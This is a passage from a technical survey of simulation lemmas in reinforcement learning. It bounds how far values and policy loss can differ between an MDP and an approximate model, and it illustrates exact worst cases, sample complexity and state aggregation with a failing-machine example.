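The lemma can fail when rewards are very small. Let M and M₁ each have a single state, with rewards of 0.005 and 0.004 per step, and let γ be 0.99. Then ε is 0.001 and V_max is 0.5, so the lemma bounds the difference in value by 0.05, but the actual difference is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The lemma fails here because it uses the same ε for rewards, which have units, and probabilities, which are unitless. Scaling the rewards so that R_max is 1 removes the problem.

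When the reward and transition errors both equal ε and γ is close to 1, this bound is about twice the standard one, again because the proof does not subtract the midpoint, but it applies to models with different numbers of states. It also extends to two ε-equivalent MDPs. A policy for their common model induces a policy in each MDP, and the values of these two policies differ by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ) in any two states that map to the same common state. The guarantee only covers policies that act the same way in every state of a group, since a policy that treats the two working states of a machine differently has no counterpart in a model that merges them. Choosing the best policy of the reduced model doubles the bound again (see "What is lost by following the best policy of a wrong model").

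### The exact worst case

The standard lemma can also be derived by following the distribution of the state over time. Start both environments in the same state. After t steps, the L1 distance between the two state distributions is at most t·ε_T, since each step adds at most ε_T. With rewards between 0 and 1, half the L1 distance limits the difference in expected reward at that step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

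Σ_t γ^t · t ε_T/2 = γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

which is exactly the transition term of the standard lemma. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same kind of sum, with a drift that grows in proportion to t.

However, the bound t·ε_T grows without limit, even though two distributions are at most 2 apart in L1. With ε_T = 0.02, it reaches 6 after 300 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap of the two distributions, which gives the exact worst case.

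At the start the overlap is 1. Write δ for ε_T/2, the largest total variation between a true next-state distribution and the model's. From any state, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1−δ. Whatever probability the two environments share at step t, at least a fraction 1−δ of it is still shared at step t+1, so

overlap after t steps ≥ (1−δ)^t.

We can picture this as two copies of the process, one in each environment, that start together. At each step they separate with probability at most δ, and we assume nothing about them after that. The linear sum adds δ at every step, even though only copies that are still together can separate.

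While the copies are together, their expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. Once they are apart, the rewards can differ by at most 1. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most

1 − (1−ε_R)(1−δ)^t.

Multiplying by γ^t and summing over all steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

The failing machine attains the bound. Its value is 1/(1−γ) in the model and 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) in reality, and the difference equals the bound with ε_R = 0. If the real machine also earns only 0.95 per step instead of 1, its value at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 is about 47.7 and the difference is about 52.3, which again equals the bound. So no bound that depends only on γ, ε_R and ε_T can be tighter. The machine is the worst case because all the misplaced probability goes from the best state to the worst, and the process never leaves the worst state.

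To compare this with the standard lemma, set ε_R = 0 and let

x = γδ/(1−γ),

which is roughly the expected number of separations within the effective horizon if nothing stopped the copies from separating again. The standard bound is x·V_max. The exact bound is V_max·x/(1+x). For small x the two agree, because x/(1+x) is close to x, and Lobel and Parr show more generally that the standard lemma is the linear approximation of theirs around zero error. At x = 1 the standard bound reaches V_max and no longer excludes anything, while the exact bound is half of V_max. As long as the standard bound is informative at all, then, it overstates the worst case by less than a factor of two.

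*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the claim that the usual simulation bounds are structurally tight. This is right for small errors. For larger errors, Lobel and Parr's improved analysis gives a smaller bound, and only that bound is tight.

The same reasoning works over H undiscounted steps, where the exact bound is

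H − (1−ε_R)(1−(1−δ)^H)/δ.

A machine that runs for 100 steps with δ = 0.01 earns about 36.6 less than the failure-free model predicts. The exact bound gives this same figure, while the standard finite-horizon bound gives 49.5.

The two-copies argument works unchanged for policies that use the whole history, because copies that have stayed together have the same history and so choose actions with the same probabilities. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses Bellman equations over histories to prove a simulation lemma for such policies, allowing errors in both rewards and transitions.

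### The bounds on the failing machine

Capping the drift at 1 is a simple way to fix the linear sum. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does this for a model that simulates H steps and then scores the final state with a reward between 0 and 1. If each simulated step has a total-variation error of at most ε_sim and the scoring is off by at most ε_eval, the prediction is off by at most ε_eval + min{1, H·ε_sim}. For the discounted machine, the cap gives Σ_t γ^t min{1, tδ}. The table shows each bound when δ = 0.01 (so ε_T = 0.02).

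| Bound on the value difference | γ = 0.9 (V_max = 10) | γ = 0.99 (V_max = 100) | γ = 0.999 (V_max = 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and Mansour | 2.0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Standard L1 lemma | 0.90 | 99 | 9,990 |
| Drift capped at 1 | 0.90 | 62.8 | 951 |
| Lobel and Parr (the true difference) | 0.83 | 49.75 | 909 |

At γ = 0.9 the choice of bound hardly matters, apart from the factor of about two in the top row. At γ = 0.999 the first two bounds are far above V_max. The exact bound is still large, because a machine with a one percent failure rate loses 91 percent of its predicted value.

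### How accurate a model has to be

The exact bound can be turned round to find the largest error that keeps the value difference below a given share p of V_max. With exact rewards, x/(1+x) has to be at most p, so

δ ≤ p(1−γ)/((1−p)γ).

For p = 10 percent, this gives the second-to-last column below. The other two columns give the error each looser bound would permit. In all three columns, δ is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance.

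| γ | Effective horizon | Even-Dar and Mansour | Standard L1 lemma | Exact bound | Failure-free steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.11% | about 2,700 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.011% | about 27,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon makes the permitted error about ten times smaller. A 10 percent tolerance keeps x small, so the standard lemma is nearly as good as the exact one. Tightening the tolerance from 10 to 1 percent of V_max makes the permitted error eleven times smaller.

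The last column gives the number of independent steps without failure that the machine's owner must observe to be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below the exact tolerance. These steps are all in one state under one action, and a larger environment needs similar evidence for every state and action that matters.

Reward errors matter much less than transition errors. With both included, the exact bound on the value difference, as a share of V_max, is (x + ε_R)/(1 + x). If the transitions are exact, a reward error of 0.05 changes the policy's value by at most 5 percent of V_max at any discount factor. If the transitions also differ and the total difference may be at most 10 percent of V_max, the same reward error takes up half of that allowance, and at γ = 0.99 the permitted δ falls from 0.11 percent to about 0.056 percent.

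### When the environment recovers

These tolerances assume that a wrong transition may cost the entire future. In many environments the process recovers. The derivation of the standard lemma subtracted V_max/2 because values can lie anywhere between 0 and V_max. If we know that all values in one of the two environments lie within a narrower range, we can subtract the midpoint of that range instead. Writing sp(V), the span of V, for the largest value minus the smallest, we get

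|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_T sp(V)/(2(1−γ)).

Suppose that repairs succeed with probability 0.2 per step, so a repair takes five steps on average, and that the model includes these repairs but assumes that a working machine never fails. At γ = 0.99, the model gives a working machine a value of 100 and a broken one about 95.2, a span of about 4.8. A true failure probability of 0.01 can then lower the value by at most about 4.8. The actual loss is about 4.5, compared with 49.75 without repairs. At γ = 0.999, the bound is about 5 percent of V_max, whereas the loss without repairs is 91 percent. The machine's recovery time limits the error, so a longer horizon does not make the relative error much worse.

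The span also explains why the values of the near-equivalent machine with two working and two broken states changed so little when two of its transition probabilities moved by 0.0001. The L1 error was 0.0002, and at γ = 0.9 the values of the working and broken states differ by about 2.7. The formula therefore bounds the change at 0.0024, which matches the figure obtained directly from a round of value iteration, while Lemma 3 of Even-Dar and Mansour gives a bound of 0.02.

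A different refinement uses the variance of the next state's value. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers two distributions p and q over numbers between 0 and 1, and proves that their means differ by at most

6σh + 8h².

Here σ is the standard deviation under p, and h² is the squared Hellinger distance, half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If the machine always works under p and has a one percent chance of failing under q, then σ is 0, h² is about 0.005 and the bound is 0.04. The means differ by 0.01, which is exactly the total variation bound, so this bound can be worse than total variation for a fixed pair of models.

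Its advantage appears when the model is learned from data. With n observations, the Hellinger distance h typically shrinks like 1/√n. When outcomes hardly vary, the h² term dominates and the error falls like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) extends this argument to whole episodes. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes the goal as bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the horizon and scale with the variance of the policies' returns. These results are consistent with the failing machine example because they concern models fitted to data by particular methods, while the example shows what can happen with an arbitrary model when we know only ε_T.

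Other refinements weight errors by how often the policy visits each state (see "Which model errors affect decisions") or measure how far the misplaced probability has moved (see "Comparing environments whose states or actions do not match").

### Averages over an unlimited future

For any fixed δ above 0, x grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the exact bound approaches V_max. The limiting case is the long-run average reward per step, a natural criterion for a system meant to run indefinitely. The machine never fails in the model, so it averages 1. The real machine, without repairs, averages 0 whether its chance of failure per step is one in a hundred or one in a billion, because it eventually breaks and the reward earned before then has no effect on an average over unlimited time. No positive tolerance on ε_T, however small, can therefore rule out a gap of 1 between the two averages.

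Kearns and Singh avoid the problem by comparing averages over T steps, and only for policies whose average has settled by then. They define a policy's ε-return mixing time as the number of steps after which its average reward stays within ε of the long-run average from every starting state. In their example, the process starts in a state with zero reward and, at each step, moves with a small probability Δ to a state that gives a large reward forever. The average begins to resemble its limit only after on the order of 1/Δ steps, and until then the agent's rewards provide little information about that limit.

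Ortner (2007), in *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, bounds the long-run average itself. He assumes that under every policy the process can get from any state to any other. The mixing time κ in his result is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the process's long-run distribution, counting a full return trip if the draw is the starting state. It turns out not to depend on where the process starts. Using a theorem by Jeffrey Hunter on perturbed Markov chains, Ortner proves that the long-run averages differ by less than

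ε_R + (κ−1) ε_T,

where ε_R and ε_T now stand for the tolerances within which he merges states. For a repairable machine with failure probability 0.01 and repair probability 0.2, κ−1 is 1/0.21, or about 4.8. If the failure probability in a second environment is 0.012, the L1 error is 0.004 and the bound is 0.019. The averages are in fact about 0.952 and 0.943, a difference of 0.009.

Ortner also shows that the mixing time cannot be dropped. His example has three states, and only the third gives a reward, of 1 per step. From state 1 the process moves to state 2 with probability 1−δ and to state 3 with probability δ. States 2 and 3 each return to state 1 with probability δ/n and otherwise stay where they are. With δ = 0.01 and n = 1000, states 1 and 2 have equal rewards and are only 0.02 apart in L1, but merging them raises the long-run average reward from about 0.01 to about 0.998. In the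 original process, each visit to state 1 is followed by a stay of about 100,000 steps in state 2 or state 3, and only 1% of these stays are in state 3. The merged state moves to state 3 with probability 0.005 at every step, so the process gets there after about 200 steps and then stays for about 100,000.

The span gives a sharper bound here too. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, describe long-run behaviour by two quantities. The gain g is the average reward per step, and the bias h(s) is the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting in state s. When the gain is the same from every state, the two satisfy

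g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′|s) h(s′).

Averaging this equation over the long-run distribution of the other environment cancels the bias except where the transitions differ, so the two gains differ by at most ε_R + ε_T·sp(h)/2. For the repairable machine, starting in working order is worth about 4.8 more than starting broken, and the bound is 0.0095, close to the true difference of 0.009. The argument does not apply to the machine that nobody repairs, because its gain in the model depends on the starting state (1 from working, 0 from broken).

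A separate way to exclude the trap is to require both environments to have the same possible transitions. Pérez (2021), in *Partially Known MDPs*, gives a version for a fixed policy with rewards between 0 and 1. If the same transitions have positive probability in both environments, every reward is within ε/2, and every positive probability is right to within a relative error of ε/(4e^(2|S|)), then

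(1−γ)|V₁ − V₂| ≤ ε.

The condition does not depend on γ, so the guarantee still holds as γ approaches 1 and for the long-run average. The guarantee holds because the normalised discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each of degree at most |S| and with no negative coefficients once the rewards are non-negative. If every probability is right to within a factor of 1+d, each polynomial changes by a factor of at most (1+d)^|S|, and the ratio by a factor of at most (1+d)^(2|S|).

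With ten states and ε = 0.1, the exponential tolerance is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. It is this small mostly because the last step of the proof crudely replaces (1+d)^(2|S|) − 1 with e^(2|S|)·d. Without that step, the proof allows a relative error of about 0.12 percent in the same case. The requirement that the possible transitions match cannot be relaxed, and the unrepaired machine shows why.

Similar conditions appear in other work. *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011), a paper on game theory, notes that over an unlimited number of stages, certain probabilities in a Markov chain can jump under small absolute changes to the transition probabilities but vary continuously under relative changes. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers environments whose probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and assumes that every member of the set allows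 the same transitions. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes a gap in the support, meaning that nonzero probabilities are bounded away from 0.

In undiscounted tasks that end at a goal and have a positive cost for each step, the corresponding danger is that the policy never reaches the goal. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) gives a simulation lemma for this setting. The lemma assumes that the policy is certain to reach the goal from every state of the model, and that the model error is small enough to ensure the policy also reaches the goal in the true environment.

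Data alone rarely establishes that two environments have the same possible transitions, since a rare transition may simply not have occurred yet.

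## What is lost by following the best policy of a wrong model

The policy loss is the difference in value, in the true environment M, between the best policy π⋆ and the policy π̂ that is best in the model M̂. If no policy's value differs by more than D between M and M̂, the policy loss is at most 2D. The simulation lemmas bound this difference in each policy's value, so they also lead to a bound on the policy loss.

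### Three steps from the best policy to the chosen one

Write V for values in M and V̂ for values in M̂. We can get from π⋆ to π̂ in three steps, whatever the starting state:

1. Move π⋆ from the true environment into the model. Its value falls by at most D.
2. Inside the model, replace π⋆ with π̂. The value cannot fall, because π̂ is the best policy there.
3. Move π̂ from the model back into the true environment. Its value falls by at most D.

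Lobel and Parr write the same argument as an identity:

V^π⋆ − V^π̂ = [V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆] + [V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂] + [V̂^π̂ − V^π̂].

The middle bracket is never positive. A loss therefore requires the model to undervalue the best policy, overvalue its own choice, or both. If the model overvalues both policies by the same amount, the two errors cancel. A planner who stops early, with a policy within η of the model's best, adds at most η to the bound. With the standard simulation lemma for D, the policy loss is at most

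2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(1−γ)².

When the model merges states, the first step may be impossible, because π⋆ has no counterpart in the model if it acts differently in merged states. Even-Dar and Mansour get around this by comparing optimal values directly. They repeat the value-iteration argument of their Lemma 3, this time starting from the reduced model's optimal values. Each round now takes a maximum over actions, which cannot enlarge the errors, so the true optimal values lie within εV_max/(1−γ) of the reduced model's. Lemma 3 puts the value of the induced policy within the same distance, and adding the two gives Lemma 4. If the reduced model is an ε-homogeneous partition of M in the L1 norm, its best policy induces a policy in M that loses at most

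2εV_max/(1−γ).

Like Lemma 3, this needs rewards scaled so that R_max is at least 1.

If two MDPs are ε-equivalent, the lemma implies that the best policy of their common model loses at most this much in either one. The lemma does not cover a policy that is best in one of the two MDPs but acts differently in states that the common model merges. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) gives a similar finite-horizon bound for using an abstract model's best policy in the original.

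### Two machines

Suppose the owner must choose between two machines, each earning 1 per step until it fails for good. Machine A never fails, and machine B fails with probability 0.02 per step. The model gives both a failure probability of 0.01, so its error for each machine is 0.01 in total variation, or 0.02 in L1. Both machines have the same value under the model, so the planner may well pick B.

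| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of either machine in the model | 9.17 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| True value of B | 8.47 | 33.6 | 47.7 |
| Policy loss if the planner picks B | 1.53 | 66.4 | 952 |
| Twice the largest value difference | 1.65 | 99.5 | 1,818 |
| Lemma 4 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the model undervalues A by 49.7 and overvalues B by 16.7. The middle bracket is zero because of the tie, so the loss is the sum of these two errors. Doubling the larger error gives 99.5, which is too high because the errors are unequal. They are unequal because an extra percentage point of failure risk lowers the value of a machine that never fails much more than that of one that already fails fairly often.

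For small errors this inequality disappears. If the model gives both machines a failure probability of δ, and B really fails with probability 2δ, the loss is

V_max · 2x/(1+2x), where x = γδ/(1−γ),

while twice the largest value difference is V_max · 2x/(1+x). At δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99 these are 1.94 and 1.96, so no general bound can replace the factor of two with anything smaller. From x = 1 upwards the doubled bound is at least V_max and says nothing.

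At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a policy loss of at most 10 percent of V_max requires a total variation error below about 0.053 percent, half the error that would guarantee the same limit on the value difference. For the two machines, the loss exceeds 10 percent of V_max at an error of 0.057 percent.

### When nothing is lost

The loss in this example comes from a tie. If the model instead gave failure probabilities of 0.005 for A and 0.015 for B, their values would be 66.9 and 40.2. Both values would be wrong, but the planner would pick A and lose nothing.

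The general condition depends on the action gap, which is the difference between the true optimal action-values of the best and second-best actions in a state. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that if every estimated action-value is off by less than half the smallest gap, the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state is optimal. The estimate for the best action is less than half a gap below its true value, and the estimate for any other action is less than half a gap above its true value, so the best action still has the highest estimate. For the machines at γ = 0.99, the gap is 66.4, so the errors must be below 33.2. If a model's failure probabilities are both within half a percentage point of the true ones, its value for A is off by at most 33.1, which just meets the condition.

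The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors reverse a ranking only if they have opposite signs. Here the planner still picks A for any error below one percentage point. At an error of exactly one percentage point, the loss can jump from 0 to 66.4, although the values in the model change smoothly.

The same reasoning applies to each state separately. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) notes that an error of size Λ in the scores of actions can change the chosen action only in states where the gap between the best and second-best actions is at most 2Λ. A wrong choice there loses at most 2Λ in value, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that harm comes mainly from gaps about as large as the noise, since the agent rarely confuses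 actions whose values differ greatly and loses little by confusing actions whose values are nearly equal. It also cautions that errors spread between states during planning, so even a clearly bad action can look best if it leads to a region whose values are greatly overestimated.

An agent that relies on values that are off by up to Λ can lose up to 2Λ at every step, for a total of up to 2Λ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 gives a bound of 200, which is more than V_max. If every policy's value in the model is within 1 of its value in the real environment, the three-step argument limits the loss to 2. This bound is smaller because the model's optimal values are exactly the values of π̂ in the model, whereas estimated values from another source need not be the values of any policy in any environment.

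When actions are continuous, there is no gap between the best action and the next best, since actions arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good. The loss can then shrink faster than the error. Suppose that running a machine at a speed d away from the best one loses g·d² in value, and that the error in the estimated value changes by at most Λ·d over that distance. The planner chooses the wrong speed only if the change in the error offsets this loss, so g·d² ≤ Λ·d. The chosen speed is then at most Λ/g from the best one, and the decision loses at most Λ²/g, so halving the error quarters this bound. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a general version, with other powers in place of the square.

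### Errors from random sampling

A bound in terms of ε_T must hold in the worst case, where the model underestimates the probability of good outcomes under the best policy and overestimates it under a bad one. Sampling errors rarely follow this pattern.

Suppose the owner estimates both failure probabilities from 200 recorded steps of each working machine. B's estimate is typically off by about one percentage point, the same size as the error in the example. But A never fails, so its record contains no failures and its estimate is exactly right. The planner can choose the wrong machine only if B's record also contains no failures, which has a probability of about 1.8 percent. Even if the planner then always picks B, the expected loss is about 1.2, compared with 66.4 for the worst-case error.

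In a larger problem, the planner compares a huge number of policies on the same data, and the one that looks best is likely to be worse than it looks. It is therefore less obvious that sampling errors stay harmless. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) settled this question for the simplest method, in which the planner draws N next states for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as the model, and follows the best policy of that model.

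Let Δ be the policy loss the planner will accept. The simulation lemma requires ε_T to be at most Δ(1−γ)²/γ. Estimating a distribution over |S| next states to that L1 accuracy can take on the order of |S|/ε_T² samples, so for each state and action the lemma demands about

|S|/((1−γ)⁴Δ²).

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor,

1/((1−γ)³Δ²)

samples are enough. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 10, and leaving out those factors, the lemma asks for a billion samples per state and action and the theorem for ten thousand.

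The number of states drops out because, as in evaluating a fixed policy, only averages of next-state values matter. If the values are fixed in advance, N samples estimate such an average to within about V_max/√N, however many next states there are. But the planner's values depend on the same samples, so this estimate does not directly apply. A guarantee that covers all |A|^|S| policies at once solves this problem, but a naive version brings back a factor of |S|.

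Agarwal and colleagues instead remove the dependence one state at a time. For each state s, they consider a copy of the estimated model in which the process stays in s forever once it arrives, and s has a chosen value u. Values in this copy do not depend on the samples drawn from s, so the ordinary statistics of averages apply to those samples. They repeat this for a fine grid of choices of u. At least one choice is close to the value of s in the estimated model, and a small change in u changes the value of every other state by no more than that amount.

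A factor of 1/(1−γ) also drops out, for a different reason. If the next state's value could vary by as much as V_max at every step, the errors would add up to about 1/((1−γ)²√N) over the horizon. But the total discounted reward lies between 0 and V_max, so its variance is at most V_max². The combined contributions of all the steps must stay within this limit, so the outcome cannot be highly uncertain at every step. The errors then add up to about 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √N), which is ten times smaller at γ = 0.99.

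The result is "minimax optimal" because, for Δ up to 1, no method can guarantee the same loss on every MDP with substantially fewer samples. Earlier work had reached the same sample size for this method only for Δ below 1/√((1−γ)|S|), which is about 0.32 in the example. Agarwal and colleagues extend the range to 1/√(1−γ), or 10. Their theorem requires an accurate solution of the estimated model, because an error of η in solving it can add 9η/(1−γ) to the loss. Value iteration can make η small with little computation.

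A model can therefore describe the environment poorly and still yield a good policy. In an environment with a million states and ten actions, where every action leads to each state with equal probability, the theorem needs roughly 240,000 samples per state and action for γ = 0.99, Δ = 10 and 95 percent confidence, if its unspecified constant is 1. About 79 percent of the possible next states would then be missing from the samples for a given state and action. The L1 error in the estimated transition probabilities would be about 1.6 out of a possible 2, which is too large for the simulation lemma to give a useful bound.

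Later work covers larger values of Δ. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves optimality for all useful sample sizes, from about |S||A|/(1−γ) samples in total, for a planner that adds small random perturbations to the estimated model's rewards. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, give a simpler analysis without the perturbations. They treat the estimated model as an average over many small deterministic worlds, each made from one recorded transition per state, action and time step. Their bound holds for every Δ, but it matches the lower bound only when the permitted probability of failure is extremely small, below e^(−100,000) for 10,000 state-action pairs and Δ = 10. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods now reach the optimal sample size even when data are scarce,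 while standard Q-learning, which learns action-values without a model, needs more samples in some cases.

All these results assume independent samples from the true environment. If a simulator has the wrong friction coefficient, more samples from it give a more precise estimate of the wrong transition probabilities, and the worst-case bounds apply again.

### Planning less far ahead

Someone who knows that a model is inaccurate can also plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the true objective. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) compares this to preventing overfitting in statistics. If the planning discount γ_p is 0 and the rewards are known, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect the choice. As γ_p rises, more policies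 can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, which gives the planner more ways to fit the noise in the data. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal when γ_p is near 1, provided the highest reward is not available in every state.

Their bound on the policy loss has two terms. With rewards up to 1, the price of looking less far ahead is at most

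1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ_p).

The loss from planning with the estimated model is at most 2/(1−γ_p)² times a statistical error. This error shrinks like 1/√n with n samples per state and action, and grows with the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. Lowering the planning discount factor γ_p reduces this loss but increases the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, so an intermediate value should be best, and that value should rise with more data.

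Experiments by Jiang and colleagues support this. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best planning discount γ_p averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing γ_p by cross-validation (planning on part of the data and evaluating the policy on the rest) did nearly as well as the best fixed choice at every sample size. They saw the same pattern in a search algorithm that samples possible futures from an accurate model of a larger problem. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

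The bound is much more pessimistic than these results. Lowering γ_p from 0.99 to 0.9 raises its first term to 90 out of a possible 100. In the random MDPs, each action can lead to half of all states, so an early choice probably has little lasting effect and a short horizon ranks actions well. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

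Planning with a shorter horizon can lose much of the achievable value in some environments, even when the model is perfect. If machine A earns 0.8 per step instead of 1, then at γ = 0.99, A is worth 80 and B 33.6. A planner using γ_p = 0.9 values them at 8 and 8.47, picks B, and loses 46.4. A shorter horizon also doesn't fix the original error, because a model that gives both machines the same rewards and failure probability values them equally at any discount factor.

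### Planning for the worst model

A robust planner considers every model within a given distance of M̂ and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the true environment is among these models, the policy achieves at least that value, a guarantee that ordinary planning on M̂ does not provide.

In the example with two machines, suppose the owner can also sign the contract that pays 0.4 per step, worth 40 at γ = 0.99. The ordinary planner values each machine at 50.3 and picks one. The result is 100 with A and 33.6 with B, or 66.8 on average if the planner breaks the tie at random. A robust planner who allows for an error of one percentage point values each machine at 33.6 and signs the contract. This raises the worst result from 33.6 to 40 but lowers the average by 26.8. The robust planner also can't tell the machines apart, because the model contains no information that distinguishes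 them.

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values*, bound how far the robust value can lie below the best achievable true value. They measure distance by how far probability has to move (see "Comparing environments whose states or actions do not match"). If the set contains every model within distance ε of the estimate, including the true one, then after summing the series in their theorem the difference is at most

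2L_r ε(1+γ)/((1−γ)(1−γL_P)).

L_r limits how fast rewards change with the state and action, and L_P, which must be below 1/γ, limits how fast the true next-state distribution changes. Since the robust policy's true value is at least the robust value, the formula also bounds its policy loss. The factor of 2 disappears if the estimate at the centre of the set is exactly right.

In one example, an agent repeatedly tosses ten fair coins and bets 1 on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last. The estimated model is correct, the discount factor γ is 0.45, L_r is 1, and L_P is 0 because tosses are independent. Guarding against errors of size ε then reduces the expected return by at most about 2.64ε. For ε = 0.5, enough to shift the expected number of heads from 5 to 5.5, this bound is 1.3, while winning every bet would earn only 1.8.

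In less favourable cases the possible loss grows quickly. When L_P is 1, the formula contains two factors of the effective horizon, just like the ordinary bound on policy loss, so it does not show that robust planning loses less than ordinary planning. The sets are also conservative, because Neufeld and Sester let the worst case occur in every state and at every step, whereas a real model is unlikely to be wrong in the most damaging direction everywhere.

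### When costs have no upper limit

Most of the bounds so far depend on V_max, which is infinite in many control problems. Typically, the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance from a target, and that distance can be arbitrarily large. The loss from using a slightly wrong controller also grows with the square of the distance, so its maximum over all states is infinite even if the controller works well near the target.

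*Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss in each state s by a weight w(s) of at least 1 that can grow with the cost. It requires the expected weight after one step to be at most κ·w(s), with γκ below 1. The factor 1/(1−γ) in the usual bounds then becomes 1/(1−γκ), and the bound on the loss in state s is proportional to w(s). The requirement on the expected weight has to hold only for a few policies, including the best policies of the two environments, whereas earlier work typically imposed it on every action in every state.

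One version of the bound is convenient to compute because it doesn't require solving the true environment. It depends on how much one round of value iteration in the true environment changes the model's optimal values, once with the best action in each state and once with the actions of π̂. Computing it does require knowing the true environment well enough to carry out that round.

Weights can help even when costs are bounded. In one example, a shop holds between −500 and 500 units of stock, where negative numbers are unmet orders. Each of ten possible customers buys a unit with probability 0.4 per day, but the model assumes 0.5 and slightly understates the cost of storage. The model's best policy orders enough each day to bring the stock up to 2, so after an initial period the stock stays between −8 and 2. An unweighted bound must also cover a shop with 500 units in stock. With weights that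 grow with storage and shortage costs, κ is 1.07. At γ = 0.75 this raises the horizon factor from 4 to about 5.1, but the bound is still much tighter for the stock levels that matter. If the condition is imposed on every action instead, only nearly constant weights satisfy it, and using no weights gives the best bound.

Rescaling costs tightens the bounds further. Multiplying every cost by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so a planner can first choose the rescaling that brings the true costs closest to the model's. If the model has the right transitions but doubles every cost and adds 1, the rescaled bound is zero, while the ordinary bound may be large. Rescaling also works for a linear system with quadratic costs whose model leaves out the random noise. The noise adds the same constant to the optimal cost from every state, and once the rescaling removes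 it, the bound correctly gives a loss of zero.

This approach requires finding suitable weights, and Bozkurt and colleagues leave open how to choose them in general. In the linear system, the weighted loss can still be infinite if the weights grow more slowly than the square of the distance. If they grow too quickly, κ may be too large to satisfy γκ < 1.

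## Finding a smaller model that is approximately equivalent

The guarantees for ε-homogeneous partitions apply to any reduced model that meets the tolerance, but they don't provide a way to find one. A simple algorithm finds the smallest model quickly when the tolerance is zero, but the problem is NP-hard when the tolerance is positive. This means that no known algorithm solves every positive-tolerance case in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

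### Splitting groups until they are stable

Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig published the exact algorithm in 2003, and Even-Dar and Mansour build on it. The algorithm first groups states that earn the same reward for every action. It then finds a group B that is not stable with respect to some group C and splits B into smaller groups whose members all have the same probability of moving into C. It repeats this step until no such group remains.

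Take a machine with three new states, two worn states and one failed state. There is only one action.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | N2 (0.5) or W1 (0.5) |
| N2 | 1 | N1 (0.5) or W2 (0.5) |
| N3 | 1 | N1 (0.8) or W1 (0.2) |
| W1 | 1 | W2 (0.9) or F (0.1) |
| W2 | 1 | W1 (0.9) or F (0.1) |
| F | 0 | F (1) |

Grouping the states by reward gives {N1, N2, N3, W1, W2} and {F}. The worn states move directly to F with probability 0.1 and the new states never do, so the first group splits into {N1, N2, N3} and {W1, W2}. Once the worn states are a separate group, the algorithm also separates N3 from N1 and N2, because N3 moves to a worn state with probability 0.2 and the other two do so with probability 0.5. All four groups are now stable, so the algorithm stops.

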